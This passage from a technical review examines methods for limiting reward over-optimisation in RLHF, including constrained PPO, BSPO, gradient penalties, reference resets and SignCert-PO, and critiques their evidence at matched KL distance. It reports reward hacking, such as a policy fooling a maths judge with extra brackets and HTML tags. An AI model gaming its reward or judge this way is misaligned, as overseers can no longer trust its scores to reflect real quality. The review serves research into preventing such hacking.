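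The existing results can't show whether the constrained methods achieve higher true reward at a given KL distance or only stop at a better distance. The PPO baseline had a KL target of 0.5, while μ-PPO and ξ-PPO had no KL target and could settle at a different distance. The paper's only plot against KL distance, including the appendix, covers PPO trained on one reward at a time. The paper plots all comparisons between the constrained methods and the baseline against training steps.

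The constrained methods and PPO also used the evaluation score differently. The constrained methods set their targets from 200 evaluation scores, 20 from each of ten preliminary runs, though the fitted surface kept its basic shape with only five per run. PPO's ten trial runs helped to choose its reward weights but not when to stop. A stricter baseline would use the same number of measurements to choose both the weights and the best checkpoint, then rerun PPO with those choices and new seeds. If ξ-PPO still scored higher at the same KL distance, it would have shifted the frontier relative to tuned PPO.

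Equal proxy rewards also don't guarantee equal evaluation scores. In one sample conversation, a speaker with a sore throat and a headache hears that an examination is needed. PPO's reply began "What's the matter?", while ξ-PPO's contained questions about the patient's condition and a possible fever. Both replies scored 0.20 on METEOR and 0 on intent, but the evaluation score was 0.64 for PPO's and 0.70 for ξ-PPO's. The fitted surface can't represent this difference because it predicts the evaluation score from the two proxy rewards alone.

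### Constrained PPO with a learned reward model

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test of the one-reward case in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*. They used an 8-billion-parameter gold model to label 30,000 response pairs. They then trained proxies with 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters on those labels, and used each proxy to train Alpaca-7B, an instruction-following model.

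One of their baselines was ξ-PPO with a single reward. They set its target by training PPO several times without a KL penalty and taking the most conservative proxy point. Their runs had few, large batches, so tanh made the weight adjust too slowly, and they clipped the weight to between −1 and 1 instead. A weight of $w$ gives an effective KL penalty coefficient of $(1-w)/w$, so a weight of 0.8 is equivalent to an ordinary coefficient of 0.25.

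The constraint kept proxy reward near its target, but gold reward continued to change. Dai and colleagues conclude that proxy reward alone may not be enough to identify where over-optimisation begins. Response length also varied unpredictably under constrained PPO and was less stable than under any of their other methods. They plot the gold rewards for constrained PPO over training but do not list the values.

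The three-answer example predicts such a change in gold reward at constant proxy reward, even with a perfectly stable optimiser. But the instability could also explain it, since an oscillating weight repeatedly pushes the policy towards answers the proxy scores highly and back again. A plot of gold reward against KL distance would help distinguish the two explanations. If the policy moved steadily closer to the initial policy while proxy reward stayed constant, the explanation from the three-answer example would be more likely.

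### Penalising unfamiliar tokens

Dai and colleagues' own method, BSPO, is meant to keep the policy within the kind of text the reward model was trained on, and it sets no reward target. They gave the reward model a second output that predicts the next token in its training responses. If this output gives a token a probability below 0.0001, BSPO treats the token as unsupported.

They tested the idea by comparing sampled responses with the initial policy's responses to the same prompts. Across three PPO runs, the proxy agreed with the gold model on 72 to 76 per cent of pairs when the sampled response contained only supported tokens, and on 58 to 62 per cent when it contained unsupported tokens. PPO produced more responses with unsupported tokens as training continued.

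BSPO trains the value network to predict −15, which is below any real value, immediately after an unsupported token. This lowers the token's advantage, but by less than the drop in predicted value. Suppose the predicted value is 2 before the token, −15 just after it and 2 again one token later, and all other TD errors are zero. With a GAE parameter of 0.95, the unsupported token's advantage is −17 + 0.95 × 17, or −0.85. With a parameter of 1, the two changes would cancel, and the penalty would not affect the expected gradient.

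This gives the value network information about where the proxy is likely to be wrong, which neither whitening nor value clipping does. In the three-answer example, a method that detected that the exploit was unsupported by the reward model's training data and removed it would reach a gold reward of 0.79 at 0.33 nats, the highest possible at that distance. The method would not help if the training data contained similar answers and the reward model still overrated them.

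In the gold-model experiments, BSPO's gold reward kept rising with all three proxies, while most of the other methods over-optimised. Dai and colleagues also compared BSPO with PPO at several KL penalty coefficients, plotting the results against KL distance. The PPO runs began to over-optimise at smaller distances, while BSPO avoided it even at larger ones. This is evidence that BSPO achieves higher true reward than KL penalties at a given KL distance, although the plot does not include constrained PPO.

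Another test used a reward model trained on the original preference data, with GPT-4o standing in for human judges. Checkpoints from steps 79 and 158 received Elo scores, which are calculated from wins and losses. The initial policy scored 1178.

| Elo score | 79 steps | 158 steps |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1182 | 1164 |
| PPO with the lowest score from an ensemble | 1202 | 1195 |
| BSPO | 1225 | 1254 |

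PPO improved slightly and then fell below its starting level. BSPO's later checkpoint won 60 per cent of comparisons with PPO's better checkpoint, so PPO would still have been worse than BSPO if stopped at 79 steps. With only two checkpoints per method and no KL distances, the test can't rule out that PPO had a better checkpoint at another point in training.

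## Training changes reported to improve true reward

BSPO needs a second output on the reward model to detect unfamiliar text. Other methods change only how the policy learns. Their developers claim higher true reward as well as steadier training, which makes these methods a useful contrast with whitening and clipping.

### Penalising steep slopes

In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues penalise the size of the policy gradient. Write $\phi$ for the policy's parameters and $J(\phi)$ for its average proxy reward. Training then maximises

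$$J(\phi) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\|\nabla J(\phi)\|^2.$$

The gradient penalty lowers the reward on the slopes of a hill but not at the top, where the gradient is zero. Suppose the proxy reward for a one-parameter policy has two bell-shaped hills of height 1, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. One standard deviation from either top, the proxy reward is 0.61, but the slope is 0.61 on the wide hill and 6.1 on the narrow one. With $\gamma = 0.04$, the penalty there is 0.007 on the wide hill and 0.74 on the narrow one. Gradient ascent from the foot of the narrow hill therefore stalls, because the penalised reward falls below zero partway up.

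An exact gradient of the penalty would require second derivatives. Ackermann and colleagues instead take a small trial step and measure how much the gradient changes. With the loss $\mathcal{L} = -J$,

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\nabla\|\nabla \mathcal{L}(\phi)\|^2 \approx \frac{\nabla \mathcal{L}\big(\phi + \varepsilon\nabla \mathcal{L}(\phi)\big) - \nabla \mathcal{L}(\phi)}{\varepsilon}.$$

The program adds $\gamma$ times this estimate to the ordinary gradient. It reuses the same sampled responses for both gradients, so this adds little computing time. In one set of experiments, the policy update took 150 milliseconds instead of 60, while generating the responses took 7.4 seconds.

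### From flat optima to an accurate proxy

In the theoretical argument for the penalty, responses are points in a continuous space. The policy outputs a mean response and adds normally distributed noise with a fixed spread. The proxy reward's slope can change only gradually across this space, and the true reward can change by at most $L$ per unit of distance.

At a flat optimum, small parameter changes hardly lower the average proxy reward. These changes can shift the average response in any direction, so the proxy can't be steep around that response. Nearby responses from the policy will therefore rarely have very different proxy scores. When they do, the proxy must be wrong, because their true rewards are almost equal.

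Let $P$ be the probability that two sampled responses lie within a distance $\delta$ of each other but differ by more than $K$ in proxy score. Let $F(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, the function that turns a difference in reward into a predicted probability of preference. If $K$ is larger than $L\delta$, the proxy's loss in predicting preferences exceeds the lowest possible loss by at least

$$2\,\big(F(K) - F(L\delta)\big)^2 P.$$

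With $K = 2$ and $L\delta = 0.5$, this is about $0.13P$.

The result is a lower bound on the proxy's error. Moving to a flat region removes the errors that come from steep slopes but leaves any others. For example, a proxy that gives slightly too much reward for each extra token is wrong even though it has no steep slopes. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their penalty could favour flat regions where the proxy is wrong. They also note that text has no obvious measure of distance, and that the true reward in mathematics may jump between a correct answer and a nearly identical wrong one.

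In the three-answer example, the penalty is smaller for the better of two policies with about the same proxy reward. For a softmax policy, the squared gradient is the sum of $\pi(y)^2(r(y)-\mathbb{E}_\pi[r])^2$ over the answers. The section on constrained RLHF compared two policies with a proxy reward of about 1.00. The one with a gold reward of 0.99 has a squared gradient below 0.0001, while the one with a gold reward of 0.43 has a squared gradient of 0.04. But a policy that always gives the exploit has zero gradient, so the penalty would not move it back.

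### Results against a KL penalty

The main RLHF test used AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, and GPT-4.1 Nano both labelled the preferences and judged the results. A second experiment trained models on grade-school mathematics. A 1.5-billion-parameter judge model that was given the correct answer rated each response from 1 to 5, and a separate program measured true accuracy.

| Per cent | Instructions, 0.5B | Instructions, 1.5B | Instructions, 3B | Maths, 0.5B | Maths, 1.5B |
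|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial policy | 12.8 | 20.6 | 26.3 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| No regularisation | 12.8 | 21.7 | 44.2 | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| KL penalty | 16.9 | 27.6 | 52.8 | 24.2 | 55.5 |
| Gradient penalty | 18.5 | 29.2 | 59.2 | 41.0 | 67.8 |

The instruction columns give win rates against reference responses. Ackermann and colleagues tuned each method and stopped each run early according to its win rate during training. If the two penalties only placed runs at different points on one gold–KL curve, their best checkpoints should be equally good. The 6.4-point gap for the largest model suggests that the curves differ, unless the KL-penalty run had not peaked by step 500. The evidence is indirect because the win rates are reported without KL distances. Repeating the whole 1.5-billion-parameter pipeline twice more gave gaps of 3.2 and 1.7 points.

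In the mathematics runs without regularisation, the policy learned to fool the judge by adding extra brackets and HTML tags. The gradient norm rose as this began. The reported accuracies were measured at the end of training, well after the unregularised policy had peaked, and neither penalty's strength was tuned for the task. They are good evidence that the gradient penalty can prevent judge hacking, but weaker evidence that it raises true reward at a given KL distance.

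In TL;DR summarisation experiments with a gold model, strong gradient penalties reduced the proxy's error on the policy's own responses to below its starting value. This supports the theory, but the best gradient-penalty run won only 58.4 per cent of comparisons in single-seed ablations with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy. A tuned KL penalty had won 62.2 per cent in the main experiment with the same model and task.

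*Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) applies a similar idea to image generators by taking gradients from a flattened version of the reward. The evaluation relies mainly on proxy metrics, with a small human study.

### Resetting the reference policy

The stronger gold-model evidence in the same paper concerns reference resets, which replace the reference policy in the KL penalty with the current policy every few hundred steps. If each round reached its exact optimum, resets with coefficient $\lambda$ would be mirror ascent with step size $1/\lambda$. After $k$ rounds they would produce the tilted policy with coefficient $\lambda/k$, so the gold–KL curve would not change.

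In real training, by contrast, Ackermann and colleagues found that resets gave the 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy more gold reward at a given KL distance than any fixed KL coefficient they tried. They also compared a run with resets and a KL coefficient of 0.3 to a run without resets and a coefficient of 0.06. After 1,200 steps the two had similar proxy rewards, but the run with resets had much more gold reward. Resets raised the final win rate from 62.2 to 78.1 per cent for this policy, and by 8 and 16 points for two of the three others. The fourth policy, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, scored 82.0 per cent with resets and 82.5 without.

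They explain the gain as implicit gradient regularisation, the tendency of stochastic gradient descent to drift towards flatter regions even without an explicit penalty. After each reset, the gradient norm jumped while reward rose quickly. Once reward levelled off, both the gradient norm and the proxy's error on the policy's responses fell, so the next round started with a more accurate proxy. Longer rounds gave a better trade-off between gold reward and KL distance, as expected under this explanation.

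The form of the KL penalty may also have contributed. These runs put the penalty in the loss, where GRPO's usual estimate penalises the KL divergence in the opposite direction, so several rounds are no longer equivalent to one round with a weaker penalty. In the three-answer example, one exact round under that penalty gives a gold reward of 0.16 at 0.33 nats. Five exact rounds with equal coefficients give about 0.44 at the same distance, closer to the tilted policy's 0.53. Resets can therefore raise gold reward even when flatness plays no part. Repeating the comparison with the penalty inside the reward would show how much of the gain remains.

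### Protecting the sign of the advantage

Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that errors that flip the sign of an advantage often cause reward hacking. A flipped sign makes the policy learn the opposite of what it should, while an error only in the advantage's size changes how far the update moves. Small errors can flip the sign. For example, a response that scores 0.1 above the average for its prompt may really be below average if the reward model overrated it by 0.2.

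Their method, SignCert-PO, estimates how easily each sign could flip. Most reward models turn a response into a list of features $h$ and compute the score as a weighted sum of those features plus a constant. For response $j$ in a group, with advantage $A_j$ and average group features $\bar h$, the smallest change in the weights that could flip the sign has size

$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\|h_j - \bar h\|}.$$

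SignCert-PO multiplies the advantage by $1 - \epsilon/\Delta_j$. In each batch, it sets $\epsilon$ so that a chosen share of responses has $\Delta_j$ below $\epsilon$. The multiplier is negative for those responses, so their update reverses. The invented example below uses $\epsilon = 0.25$.

| Response | Advantage | Distance from average features | Δ | Multiplier | New advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
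| A | 2.0 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.2 | 1 | 0.20 | −0.25 | −0.05 |
| C | −0.2 | 1 | 0.20 | −0.25 | 0.05 |
| D | −2.0 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.75 | −1.50 |

Responses A and D start with advantages of the same size, but A loses more because its features are more unusual.

Ono and colleagues compared the method with Dr.GRPO, a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. An 8-billion-parameter gold model judged summaries from a 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy:

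| Win rate (%) | End of training | Best during training |
|---|---|---|
| Dr.GRPO | 21.0 | 55.8 |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0 | 62.1 |

The gap between SignCert-PO and Dr.GRPO shrinks from 39 points at the end of training to about 6 at their best checkpoints, so stopping Dr.GRPO there would have achieved most of the benefit. The remaining gap suggests that SignCert-PO has a higher peak, and the plot of gold reward against KL distance supports this. Dr.GRPO's gold reward peaked at about 100 nats, at a lower value than SignCert-PO held at the end of training. SignCert-PO reached a comparable or higher gold reward at a much smaller KL distance. Raising Dr.GRPO's KL coefficient kept its policy closer to the initial one but did not bring its gold reward up to SignCert-PO's peak.

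This is direct evidence of a frontier shift for one policy on one task. The method still needs a KL penalty, since gold reward collapsed for both methods with a penalty coefficient of 0.001. On the same task with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy, SignCert-PO's final win rate was 66.0 per cent, slightly below Dr.GRPO's 66.9. On AlpacaFarm with a policy of the same size, SignCert-PO's win rate was 48.6 per cent, compared with 26.9 for Dr.GRPO.

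In another ablation, Ono and colleagues dropped the features and used only the size of the advantage. In effect, this subtracts the same amount from the size of every advantage in the batch, which reverses the sign of the smallest ones. The final win rate was 54.3 per cent, so this rule prevented most of the collapse. But it didn't beat Dr.GRPO's best checkpoint, so only the version with features shows a clear gain over early stopping.

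A more accurate proxy during training doesn't guarantee a better policy. When the proxy had overfitted after being trained on preference data for 20 epochs, SignCert-PO kept it more accurate on the policy's responses than Dr.GRPO did, but produced a lower final win rate. This held at all six settings tested, with win rates of 43 to 56 per cent for SignCert-PO against 64 per cent for Dr.GRPO. These were single-seed runs.

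### Can subtracting the mean flip signs?

Mean subtraction can remove sign errors. If the reward model overrates every response to a prompt by 1 point, subtracting the group's mean cancels the error. But Ono and colleagues point out that overrating only one response raises the mean, which can flip the signs of the other responses' scores after subtraction. In this invented group, the reward model scores the first four responses correctly but overrates the fifth by 2 points.

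| Response | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Correct advantage | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Proxy score minus its mean | 0.1 | −0.2 | −0.5 | −0.7 | 1.3 |
| Proxy score minus its median | 0.3 | 0.0 | −0.3 | −0.5 | 1.5 |

Overrating one response makes the second look worse than average, even though the proxy scored the second correctly. Subtracting the median instead of the mean avoids this, but the overrated response still gets the largest positive advantage.

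Small groups can also flip the sign of a response's advantage when every score is correct. *CoRPO* (2025) notes that the sample mean falls below the policy's true average about half the time, so a slightly below-average response can receive a positive advantage. Kim (2026), in *MC-GRPO*, compared small groups with a reference group of 128 responses on mathematical problems and found that flips were most common in groups of two and four. Deliberately flipping 5 per cent of signs lowered accuracy by about 4 per cent. Replacing the mean with the median raised a 1.7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 78.9 to 83.5 per cent with two training responses per prompt. The gain was only 0.07 percentage points with eight.

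PPO's advantage whitening subtracts a mean that is usually taken over many tokens. In a batch of 1,000 tokens, an error of 2 in one advantage shifts the mean by only 0.002, so it can change the sign of other advantages only if they are already almost zero. Dividing by the standard deviation never changes a sign. Whitening should therefore cause few sign changes from such errors, but it also can't correct the sign of an advantage when the reward model overrates a response.

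Random and systematic sign errors also have different effects. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) analyses pass-or-fail rewards that flip at random, and proves that training still improves on the reference policy but settles at a lower success rate than it would without the flips. Over-optimisation occurs only when errors repeatedly favour the same kind of response, because the policy can then learn to produce more of it.

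### Length regularisation in direct alignment

Earlier work on DPO shows that a frontier shift need not prevent over-optimisation. DPO has no separate reward model, but it can exploit a preference for long answers in its training data. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, subtracted $\alpha$ points of reward per token. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, the loss becomes

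$$-\log F\left(\lambda\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y_w)} - \lambda\log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y_l)} + \alpha\big(|y_w| - |y_l|\big)\right),$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens. The length term makes the policy learn less from pairs in which the longer response won. With $\alpha = 0.01$, a pair whose preferred response is 50 tokens longer starts with a gradient weight of 0.38. A pair whose preferred response is 50 tokens shorter starts with 0.62.

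At equal average length, some regularised runs won almost 20 per cent more often on dialogue and almost 15 per cent more often on summaries. Those runs also had larger KL distances, so the comparison doesn't show that regularisation raises true reward at a given KL distance.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues plotted win rate against KL distance for a 2.8-billion-parameter model with and without length regularisation, which allows a comparison at matched KL. Regularisation changed the curve, but both versions still over-optimised, and regularisation may have made over-optimisation worse. At small KL distances, the regularised model won less often than the standard one.

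Length also explained more of the implicit reward in runs with small KL distances. GPT-4, the judge in these tests, tends to favour longer answers, so some of the standard model's early advantage may have come from length. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) later changed how DPO calculates the likelihood of long responses. The change shortened outputs by 10 to 40 per cent and improved performance.

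The invented gold–KL curves in the section on gold-reward experiments show the difference between raising gold reward at a given KL distance and preventing its later fall. The curve with the smaller $\beta$ is higher at every distance in the table but still falls after its peak. Stopping at the peak of the other curve would prevent the fall without raising gold reward at any distance.

### Information that whitening and clipping lack

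Whitening and ratio clipping use only advantages and probabilities, so they treat a good response and an exploit identically if both have the same proxy score and token probabilities. SignCert-PO, reward-model ensembles and BSPO use some information about where the proxy may be unreliable. SignCert-PO can treat the exploit differently if it has unusual features, ensembles can if their models disagree about it, and BSPO can if it contains unfamiliar tokens.

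Among policies with equal proxy reward, the gradient penalty favours those in flatter regions, but it does not directly measure the proxy's errors. Length regularisation favours shorter answers, which helps to the extent that the preference data is biased towards long ones. Either preference can be wrong in a new setting.

Whitening and clipping can still change the path of training and hold back an exploit by accident, as ratio clipping did in the three-answer example.
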